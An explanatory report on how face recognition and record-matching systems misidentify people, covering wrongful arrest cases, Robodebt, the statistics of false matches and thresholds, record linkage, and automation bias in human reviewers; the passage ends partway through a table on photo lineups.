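# How misidentification by automated systems is discovered, contested and remedied

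## What is a misidentification harm, and what does correcting one involve?

A misidentification is an error in which an automated system mistakes a person for someone else, or wrongly marks the right person as an offender, fraudster or debtor. Such errors arise in fairly routine work. Police run photographs of unknown suspects through face recognition software, some shops scan the faces of people who enter, and benefit agencies compare sets of records to look for overpayments. The harm begins when someone acts on a wrong result, as when an officer makes an arrest, a guard tells a customer to leave, or an agency demands money. The affected person is the one who suffers these consequences, and at first may be the only one with reason to know that the result is wrong.

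### Two kinds of error

An identity error attributes one person's acts to another. Detroit police made one in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition search wrongly pointed to him. A status error identifies the right person but puts them in the wrong category. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised welfare debts from tax data, identified people correctly but demanded money that many of them did not owe.

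Disproving an identity error takes different facts from disproving a welfare debt. An alibi or a physical difference may be enough to disprove an identity error. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), point out that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had full tattoo sleeves, unlike the suspect in the photo. A welfare recipient disputing a debt agrees that the name on the letter is correct, and has to show instead that the figures were wrong or that the law did not permit the calculation.

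A single system can produce both identity errors and status errors. Suppose a shop uses cameras that alert staff when they detect a face on a watchlist. A customer who is flagged because they resemble a listed shoplifter suffers an identity error. A customer who is correctly recognised, but whom staff put on the list after a mistaken accusation, suffers a status error. Better software would help the first customer but make things worse for the second, because the alert would then go off reliably at every visit.

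Engineers also divide errors into false positives and false negatives. NIST, the US standards agency that tests face recognition software, defines a false positive as wrongly linking two different people and a false negative as failing to link two images of the same person. In face recognition, a false positive is also called a false match. In fraud detection, a false positive is an honest claimant whom the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudster whom it passes.

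*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that the accuracy of an algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions reflects both false positives and false negatives, though the two may have different implications for the quality of the decisions. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 90 honest claimants and misses 10 fraudsters has the same accuracy as one that wrongly flags 10 and misses 90 in the same population.

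Misidentification mainly involves false positives, the errors that put an innocent person in the place of a guilty one. In a criminal investigation, a false negative leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false positive could lead to the detention of the wrong person, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. The report also notes that requiring a closer resemblance before the software reports a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The number of innocent people who come under suspicion therefore depends partly on how close a resemblance the operator chooses to require.

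False negatives can sometimes lead to accusations too. If an employer uses face recognition to record attendance, an employee whom the software repeatedly fails to recognise may be accused of missing work, even though the software made no false match. What counts as a "positive" depends on what the operator is looking for.

### Discovery, contestation and remedy

Correcting a misidentification takes three stages: discovering that the result was wrong, contesting the decision based on it, and obtaining a remedy once someone with the power to provide it accepts the error. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (2024), the online edition of a paper that Felstiner, Abel and Sarat first published in 1980–81, describes how a dispute forms. A person perceives an injury (naming), holds somebody responsible for it (blaming), and then demands something of them (claiming). The process can stop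 at any of these points, and many injuries are never challenged.

Blaming is often the weak point when an automated system misidentifies someone, because a person who knows she is innocent may not know that software led to her arrest. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. In Yu and Wessler's account, the bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition software had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized". Williams learned about the software later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* describes other US arrests in which nobody disclosed the misidentification to the defendant.

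Any count of such cases therefore includes only discovered errors, and the number of undiscovered ones is unknown. Yu and Wessler, writing in 2026, list Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false face match. Their list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit over a 2024 arrest in Kentucky was covered by the trade press that November.

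Who can discover an error depends on what each party is in a position to know:

- The affected person knows where she was, or what she earned, but must also find out that a system was involved and what it matched her to.
- A lawyer can ask for the file, and has to know that a search or an automated calculation may lie behind it.
- Journalists can connect cases that look unrelated, provided that enough of the people concerned come forward.
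- An auditor needs the past decisions and some independent way of telling which were right. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* suggests a more intensive review of a sample.
- A regulator or ombudsman may notice a rise in complaints before anybody can explain it.
- Courts mostly know what the parties put in front of them, so they seldom discover an error unaided.

Contestation is a challenge to whether a decision was correct or lawful. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contestability from recourse. Recourse tells a person what to change about herself to get a better result next time, as when a rejected borrower learns that a higher income would have secured the loan. This does not help someone wrongly identified as a thief, who needs the decision reviewed and corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues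 argue that research on explaining algorithms has concentrated on recourse and neglected contestability.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to a public discussion paper on AI and found that they treated contestability as a protection for individuals. Most of the submissions wanted the same processes as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. Actual challenges take more forms. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 public disputes over AI systems, few of them about misidentification, and found direct appeals to the organisation, complaints to regulators, street protests and lawsuits. Affected individuals usually began the challenge when the harm was tangible and fell on identifiable people. Public-interest groups supported them, or acted for whole populations when the harm was too diffuse for any one person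 to prove.

At this stage, a challenger must know whom to challenge. In the cases that Pi and colleagues examined, individuals tended to obtain some remedy when they could document the harm well and trace it to an identifiable actor or decision. Tracing it can be difficult when several people are involved. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator circulated the image, an unnamed member of an email list ran the search, and detectives in three counties sought warrants. Lawyers can help by turning a sense of injustice into a claim against a particular body on a particular ground, as Victoria Legal Aid, an Australian legal service, did when it challenged the lawfulness of Robodebt in the Federal Court in 2019.

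Remedies vary as much as the harms. The UN's guidance on business and human rights, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 25* reproduces, lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punishment of those responsible, and measures to prevent a repetition. For a misidentified person, restitution may mean release from jail, deletion of a watchlist entry or repayment of a debt. Restitution rarely covers every loss. Kimberlee Williams left a Maryland jail in December after prosecutors dropped the last charges against her, but she had already lost her job and had no phone or money to get home. Whoever decides on compensation needs an account of losses like these, which the file that led to the arrest will not contain.

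### Three settings

The way a result leads to a loss differs between police investigations, shops and welfare agencies. In a face search, the probe image is the photograph of an unknown person that someone submits, and the gallery is the set of stored faces the software compares it with.

| Setting | What the system compares | Who acts on the result | What the person can lose | Who has power to put it right |
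|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest after a face match | A probe image with a gallery of known people | Detectives, who may seek a warrant | Liberty, work, legal costs | Police, prosecutors, courts |
| Facial recognition in a shop | Faces of people entering with a watchlist | Shop staff and guards | Access to the shop, reputation | The retailer or its supplier, a data protection regulator, courts |
| Automated welfare decision | One agency's records with another's, or a claimant's details with a risk profile | The benefit agency, sometimes debt collectors | Benefits, savings, wages | The agency, a review tribunal, courts |

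A person who is arrested eventually goes before a court, whether or not she complains. A welfare demand comes with a letter, so the recipient knows about the decision but often cannot see how the agency reached it. When a guard asks a shopper to leave, she gets no hearing and may get nothing in writing, and nothing further happens unless she pursues the matter herself.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact. If the evidence is too weak to settle the question, the party with the burden loses. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden. A creditor who sues over an unpaid debt ordinarily has to prove that the debt exists.

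When an institution acts first and checks later, the burden of proof can shift to the affected person, sometimes without any change in the law. While the institution is still considering whether to act, doubt can protect the person from a warrant, a deduction or a ban. Once it has acted, the institution benefits from doubt, because the jail term or debt continues until somebody, usually the affected person, produces a reason to stop it.

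In criminal cases the prosecution always has the duty to prove guilt, but in practice a misidentified person may have to prove their innocence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio on suspicion of check fraud, and that the charges were dropped only after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. His lawsuit alleges that the detective failed to investigate or verify his identity adequately. Yu and Wessler write that detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case made no attempt to establish where she had been, although social media posts with Oklahoma location tags would have shown that she could not be the right person.

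In welfare cases, an agency can openly shift the burden of proof to the recipient. Robodebt letters asked recipients to disprove a discrepancy or pay, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The proof might be payslips several years old. *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024) notes that the benefits agency, Centrelink, had earlier told recipients to keep such records for only six months.

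An agency has good reason to ask claimants about a discrepancy, because they know their own earnings better than any official does and asking them is the cheapest way to settle it. That does not justify treating silence, or a lost payslip, as proof of a debt, especially when the agency has better ways to find out. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to request or compel the same bank statements and payslips itself.

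One way to move the burden back is to suspend the consequences during a challenge. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the agency neither begin nor continue recovering a debt while the recipient disputes it, unless a law expressly allows that. The government accepted the commission's recommendations in full or in principle, but O'Brien and Chen observe that it did not explicitly agree to create the debt recovery policy that was to contain this rule. Suspension works better for debts than for arrests. An arrest that has already happened cannot be suspended, so in policing the identification has to be checked before a warrant is issued.

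### Correcting a case and correcting a system

Correction can be individual or systemic, and an institution can do either without the other. Individual correction undoes the consequences for one person. Systemic correction changes whatever produced the error, which may be the software, the data, or the rules people follow when they receive a result.

In Detroit, clearing two misidentified people did not prevent the wrongful arrest of a third. Police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, and Yu and Wessler list all three as wrongful arrests after false face matches. The police chief blamed Woodruff's arrest on "poor investigative work", not on the technology. Pi and colleagues class that answer among the ways institutions defend a contested system, but concede that such explanations are sometimes valid. If the chief was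 right, the problem to fix was how officers used matches. The settlement of Williams's lawsuit did change the rules for this, and officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup.

Institutions have an incentive to settle a single case without changing anything else. Pi and colleagues found that they often kept individual remedies separate from wider changes. Officials in Arkansas, for example, gave back pay to people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut, but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm. The state abandoned it only after lawsuits and a public outcry. Wider changes can also come before individual remedies. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the families suing it had obtained a result. Pi and colleagues drew their cases from publicly visible disputes and chose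 them for variety, so their study does not show how common these patterns are.

The two kinds of correction require different evidence. To clear herself, Kimberlee Williams needed to show only that she was in Oklahoma. Her case alone could not establish how often the software or the detectives made mistakes, since even a good system will make some. Estimating that rate requires reviewing many decisions together, and the institution that made them usually holds the records.

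Successful challenges can help reveal a wider error if someone collects them. When a tribunal cancels one person's debt, the same calculation still applies to everyone else unless an official reports the ruling to the people who run the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for referring significant tribunal cases to senior officers. It also wanted important first-instance social security decisions published. In its response, the Australian Government acknowledged the commission's finding that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

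Even an order to change the system may take years to have any effect. In Idaho, a budgeting formula cut some people's Medicaid support. When they asked to see how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. They argued that this secrecy denied them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a commitment to replace the formula. Pi and colleagues report that the state had still not finished replacing it by 2026.

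## How does a matching system pick the wrong person?

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face compares the face at the camera with a single stored image of the owner. Police searches and shop watchlists use a one-to-many search, which compares a probe image with every face in a gallery. Each face added to the gallery is another chance of finding a stranger who looks similar.

### From a photograph to a name

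Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation, describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. The software finds the face in the probe image and aligns it to a standard position.
2. A neural network converts the face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.
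3. The software compares this template with the template of every face in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, a number for how alike the two images look to the software.
4. The system returns either a fixed number of the highest-scoring faces, in order, or only those that score above a threshold, the minimum score that the operator has set for reporting a match.

The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports the Ohio defendant Qeyeon Tolbert, quotes a description of the template as a map of distances between facial features. That is a little misleading for current software, because the network learns its own measurements during training, and most of them don't correspond to anything an analyst could point to. A person therefore can't usefully dispute a single number in a template the way she could dispute a wrong height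 in a police description.

The choice in step 4 matters most to an innocent person. Police investigators usually ask for a fixed number of candidates, which amounts to a threshold of zero. In Grother's illustration, a search returns eight faces with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016, and the last barely resembles the probe image. If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, the software still ranks somebody first, and every name it returns is wrong. Grother gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation as 100%.

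The search in Tolbert's case returned at least eight candidates, and the ACLU's brief cites a Detroit police employee's testimony that searches there could return as many as 500. At most one candidate on such a list can be the right person, so police policies and vendors describe a result as an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but does not establish identity.

A search with a threshold above zero can return no candidates, which is the correct result when the person is not in the database. Live systems depend on this, and the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2026) states in its test of one that a search should return no candidate for a passer-by who is not on the watchlist. But operators can change the threshold, and Grother shows a search that returns nothing at 45 and two leads at 42. An investigator who lowers the threshold after an empty search gets names to pursue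 without learning anything new about the suspect.

### The chance of at least one false match

Let p be the false match rate, the probability that the software matches two images of different people in a single comparison. The probability that one comparison does not produce a false match is 1 − p. For a search of a gallery of N strangers to produce none, all N comparisons must come out right, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

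1 − (1 − p)^N

When N × p is much smaller than 1, the chance of a false match is close to N × p. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with p set at one in a million. Each visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being falsely matched, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would average about five false alerts a day.

With the same p and a gallery of one million, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is 63%. With 12 million it is 99.9994%. An operator who wanted false matches in only one search in a thousand at that size would need a p of about one in 12 billion. Operators usually respond by raising the threshold, which makes the system miss more true matches. Grother adds that some algorithms don't follow the formula and produce false matches at a roughly constant rate as the gallery grows.

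The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so that one false match doesn't change the chance of another, and that each has the same p. Neither assumption is quite true in practice. The same probe image is used in all N comparisons, so a poor one may resemble many people at once, and galleries contain twins and other relatives. When the risk varies between probe images, the overall share of searches with a false match can be lower than the formula predicts, even though some people face a much higher risk. Suppose that half of all probe images carry no risk of a false match and the other half carry twice the average risk in each comparison. In a gallery of one million, the share of searches with a false match falls from 63% to 43% overall, but is 86% for the riskier half.

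### What "99.98% accurate" leaves out

Suppliers like to sum up performance in one percentage, and Facewatch, a British company that provides facial recognition to shops, has advertised 99.98%. Suppose that a system with this figure makes the right decision about 99.98% of visitors, whether or not they are on the watchlist. It then wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 people who are not on the list. How many of its alerts are false depends on the base rate, the share of visitors who really are on the list. For 100,000 visits:

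| Visits by people on the watchlist | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

All three rows describe the same software. In the first row, a guard who approaches a flagged customer is twice as likely to be facing the wrong person as the right one.

This calculation required a guess about what the percentage measures. If 99.98% is the share of alerts that are correct, only one alert in 5,000 is false. If it is the share of single comparisons that are correct, and errors are independent, a watchlist of 500 faces would produce a false alert for nearly one visitor in ten. The figure also doesn't show what threshold the supplier used, how large the watchlist was, how good the cameras were, or whether a person had already removed bad matches. Overall accuracy is an especially weak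 measure when few visitors are on the list. If one visitor in 10,000 is listed, a system that never issues an alert is correct for 99.99% of visitors.

Police figures show that a live system can be far more accurate than the shop's system in the first row. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true. The other 10 were false, which is about one alert in 200, or 0.0003% of the faces scanned. The same force reported one false alert from almost half a million scans in Croydon, south London, though Statewatch's *England* (2026) points out that it had not released the full evaluation.

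A low error rate does not guarantee useful alerts. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology. Their false match rate was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance

Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 after a search returned a 93 percent similarity score, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, so this result did not mean there was a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the man in the video.

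Grother compares how three algorithms scored the same two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave the pair 6803.72, and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 0.562, a bigger number than Paravision's. But about one in 500 pairs of strangers would reach that score on the NEC algorithm, and Grother counts it as a failed match. A developer can rescale any of these scores to run from 0 to 100 and add a percent sign without changing its strength as evidence.

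To turn a score into a probability that the match is correct, an analyst needs to know how often strangers score that high, how often true matches do, and how likely the person was, before the search, to be the right one. Suppose that only one pair of strangers in a million scores 93 or higher. A search of 12 million faces would turn up about 12 strangers with such a score. If the offender is also in the gallery and scores at least 93, each of the 13 people has about an 8% chance of being the offender, unless there is other evidence. If the offender is not in the gallery, all 12 matches are wrong.

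### What the latest tests found

The leading algorithms are now very good at finding people who are in the gallery. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest one-to-many evaluation, including searches of 12 million identities in mugshot photographs, and that its errors in border identification had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The announcement gives no absolute error rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put NEC's miss rate at 0.15%.

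Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. He says a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the search photograph is reasonably good, with exceptions such as twins.

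These results are hard to reconcile with the ACLU brief's general claim that the technology is "inherently unreliable". But the brief is right on a narrower point, that a miss rate is measured on people who are in the gallery and doesn't show what happens when the offender isn't in it and the software ranks strangers.

False match rates also differ between groups of people. NIST's 2019 study, whose results for particular products are now out of date, found higher rates for women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, with large variations between algorithms. The differences persisted in later software. Grother gives figures for a 2023 Innovatrics algorithm at one fixed threshold, comparing strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or under once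 in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 once in 72. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on how developers build the software.

In Britain, NPL (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that police used to search the Police National Database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a candidate. At a lower threshold setting, this rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

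The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Cognitec said upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Almost a year later, police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

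A racial gap in false positives can appear or disappear depending on the match threshold. In an earlier NPL test of NEC's live system, which Computer Weekly covered in 2023, false positives rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and significantly more Black subjects than Asian or white subjects had false positives at those thresholds. The Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 results came from a threshold of 0.6. A claim that a system is unbiased therefore applies only to a particular threshold and is no longer supported if an operator lowers it.

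The makeup of the gallery also affects the number of false matches. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from a group whose members falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from a group where the rate is one in 10 million. He assumes that people match only within their own group. If police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, they should expect about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

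### Blur, angle and low resolution

Poor photographs cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother warns that a bad image can score high against the wrong person, and shows an example in which the face is only 32 by 24 pixels. Very small images leave out much of the detail that separates one face from another. Turning the head away from the camera also raises both error rates. The algorithms that found Grother in profile were searching photographs that included him, but the same pose can raise a stranger's score.

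A threshold chosen on good photographs therefore does not produce the promised false match rate on a still from a security camera. The image in Tolbert's case was such a still, and the ACLU says the suspect was far from the store camera and looking away at an angle. British inspectors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely, according to Bot Mutiny. Operators can set up the software to reject such images before a search begins.

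### How two people's records become one

Benefit agencies mostly match records rather than faces. If both files use the same reliable identity number, the software can match records by that number. Otherwise it has to compare names, birth dates and addresses to estimate whether two records describe the same person, a task known as record linkage.

The software first standardizes the data, for instance by removing accents and punctuation, so that "O'Brien" and "OBRIEN" match. Comparing every record with every other would take too long, so the software usually compares only pairs that share something, such as a birth year or a postcode. It then scores each pair field by field, often giving partial credit for similar values like "Smith" and "Smyth".

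The classic method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, weighs each field by asking how much more often it would agree for one person's records than for two strangers'. Here are invented but plausible figures for two records with the same name and birth date and different addresses:

| Field | How often one person's records show this | How often strangers' records do | Weight |
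|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 95% | 0.1% | 950 |
| First name agrees | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| Birth date agrees | 97% | 0.005% | 19,400 |
| Address differs | 30% | nearly 100% | 0.3 |

The product of the weights is about 525 million. (Software normally adds their logarithms, which is equivalent.) The different address hardly counts against the match, because people move. If the agency is looking for one person in a file of 10 million, the odds that a given record is the right one are about 1 to 10 million before any comparison. The evidence raises them to about 52 to 1 in favour, or a 98% probability.

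Now suppose both names are common in the relevant population, so that strangers share the surname 1% of the time and the first name 5% of the time. The combined weight falls to about 10.5 million and the probability to 51%. A system that uses the same weights for every name would still score the pair as a near-certain match. People with common names are therefore wrongly matched more often, much as members of some groups are in face searches.

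Multiplying the weights also assumes that the fields are independent. Twins share a surname, a birth date and often an address, so the system can count one fact, that they are twins, as three separate pieces of evidence. Officials sometimes enter 1 January for refugees who do not know their birth date, so a match on that date is much weaker evidence than the table implies.

Pairs of records that score above an upper threshold are linked, and pairs that score below a lower one are not. Fellegi and Sunter left the pairs in between for clerks to examine. The system may then merge linked records under one identifier, which can put one person's wages or debts in another's file. If record A matches B, and B matches C, some systems merge all three even if A and C look nothing alike. A merged record with two people's addresses can then match new records belonging to either person. Even a correct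 link can lead to a false debt if the agency miscalculates from the joined data, as happened under Robodebt.

Separating two people whose records have been merged requires knowing which file each entry came from. If the system overwrote one person's address with the other's during the merge, that information may be gone.

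## Why do human checks let false matches through?

Police forces and suppliers often say that a person checks each match before anyone acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on how well reviewers compare unfamiliar faces and what they already know when they do. The software also makes the comparison difficult because it selects the people who look most like the person in the probe image.

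### How well people compare strangers' faces

Most people recognise friends easily, even in bad photographs, but they are much worse with strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photo cards with the people presenting them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. In further tests they did no better than students, and officers with longer service were no more accurate.

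Choosing from a list of search results is harder still. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated a check that Australian passport staff use to catch people applying under a second name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned eight candidates for each applicant. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest showed only strangers. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say the applicant was not there.

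| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50% but caught no fraudsters. Individual passport employees scored between 20% and 85%.

The ACLU cites this research in a 2024 court brief, saying that human operators make errors half of the time when they choose from candidate lists. That figure is right for this test, but some of the errors were failures to find an applicant who was in the list, which would not get an innocent person arrested. The photographs of adults were also taken almost ten years apart on average. The test may have been too easy in one respect, because real passport fraud is rare and staff nearly always see lists that do not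 include the applicant.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on false matches from four current commercial algorithms. Each person judged 12 pairs of high-quality photographs, nine of which showed two different people. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would pass only a loose threshold, one that falsely matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They wrongly accepted 21% of those that would pass a much stricter threshold, between one in 100,000 and one in a million. They also rejected a third of the true matches.

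A strict threshold leaves only the closest lookalikes, which people find hardest to tell apart, so a reviewer is less likely to clear anyone it still falsely matches. It also lets far fewer false matches through overall, so operators should not lower it for that reason. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold that falsely matches one in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5% of them let about 85 through. A threshold that falsely matches one in 100,000 produces about 10, and reviewers who miss 21% of them let about two through.

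The choice of algorithm also matters. Reviewers accepted one algorithm's false matches nearly twice as often as another's, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse in practice, where images are poorer and galleries are larger. Not knowing the software's result also gave their reviewers an advantage that real ones often lack.

### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

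Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and to discount evidence against it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured it in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 volunteers, who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, that read "same person" or "different people". Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 25% of the time when the label read "same person", 19% with no label, and 17% when it read "different people".

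The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers wanted before they answered "same", but did not make them worse at seeing differences between faces. Labels from a supposed human had about the same effect as labels from a computer, so a colleague's opinion can bias a reviewer just as a computer's output can.

Reviewers who decide before they see the software's answer can still be swayed by its mistakes. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated system's verdict, and could then change their answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own accuracy. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31% and 45%,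 depending on how long they had seen the faces. These last figures are rough because the system made only six errors in 78 pairs. Participants also could not look at the photographs again before their final answer.

In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that participants often failed to correct a simulated facial recognition system, even when it erred only on pairs that people usually find easy. Participants also overruled many of its correct answers. If the only question is whether two good photographs look like the same person, an untrained reviewer may make the final decisions less accurate than a good system's own answers. A better argument for human review is that a person can consider things the software ignores, such as a tattoo or an alibi.

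Reviewers' beliefs about the software's accuracy also affect how well they catch its mistakes. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 participants that the same algorithm was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Wrong advice harmed participants' decisions more when they believed the 95% figure. A supplier that advertises near-perfect accuracy to shops may therefore weaken the human check that its customers rely on.

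One possible fix is to show the software's answer only on request. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 participants, who asked for advice on about 27% of face pairs. Their overall accuracy did not improve. They avoided some bad advice but also missed good advice, and they tended to follow whatever advice they asked for.

Police search software may also display a candidate's criminal record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public judged two mock searches with three candidates each. All six candidates were presumably innocent, but 74% of participants named a culprit in one search and 57% in the other.

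In the first search, the researchers randomly assigned confidence scores to the faces. Participants thought the face with a score of 98 looked more like the culprit than the face with 84, but they were no more likely to choose it. In the second search, the researchers randomly assigned short biographies to the faces. Of the participants who named someone, 51% chose the man with a history of similar crimes, about twice as many as either of the others. The criminal history may have done more harm than the score, though the two searches used different faces, and all the men were white in one and Black in the other.

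### Trained examiners and second reviewers

Facial examiners are specialists who compare faces feature by feature. The seven in the passport experiment did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often, and that is the kind of error that harms innocent people. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else.

Larger studies also favour specialists. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people on masked faces. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a difficult test on which students had error rates over 30% and professional groups under 10%. According to UNSW Sydney (2018), whose researchers worked on that study, combining human and computer decisions gave the most accurate results. The examiners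 and the algorithm judged the faces separately, and the researchers combined their ratings afterwards. This is quite different from a review in which the person sees the software's answer first.

Few people who run face searches are examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training in it.

Expertise does not remove bias either. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people watched imitation security footage and then decided whether a face matched it. For some videos, they first read a supposed expert's conclusion. The expert's opinion influenced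 their decisions, and people who were better at recognising faces were no less affected, though only one participant qualified as a "super-recogniser".

A second reviewer is most useful when they do not know what the first one decided. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this blind verification for every face search judgment.

### Why a witness may pick the same lookalike

Detectives may ask a witness to confirm a face match. In the United States this often means a photo lineup, with the suspect's picture among five "fillers", pictures of people police do not suspect. If the witness picks the suspect, detectives seem to have two pieces of evidence.

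A witness's identification of the suspect is not independent of the software's match. The software selected the suspect because he looks like the offender, and the witness is also looking for a resemblance. If the software is wrong, the witness is likely to make the same mistake.

The fillers, the other people shown in a lineup, can make this worse. Software picked Robert Williams's photograph from millions, while a detective chose the fillers from photographs that police had saved. The psychologist Margaret Kovera wrote in an expert report for Williams's lawsuit that he very probably looked more like the offender than any of the fillers. Police also used lineups after software falsely matched Porcha Woodruff and Robert Dillon.

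Some invented figures illustrate how much value the evidence loses. Suppose detectives have a suspect who is 10% likely to be guilty, and a witness picks the real offender 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. When the offender is absent, the witness picks somebody half the time.

| If the suspect is innocent | Chance that the witness picks him | Probability of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|
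| He looks no more like the offender than the fillers do | 8% | 44% |
| He is a lookalike among weaker fillers | 40% | 14% |

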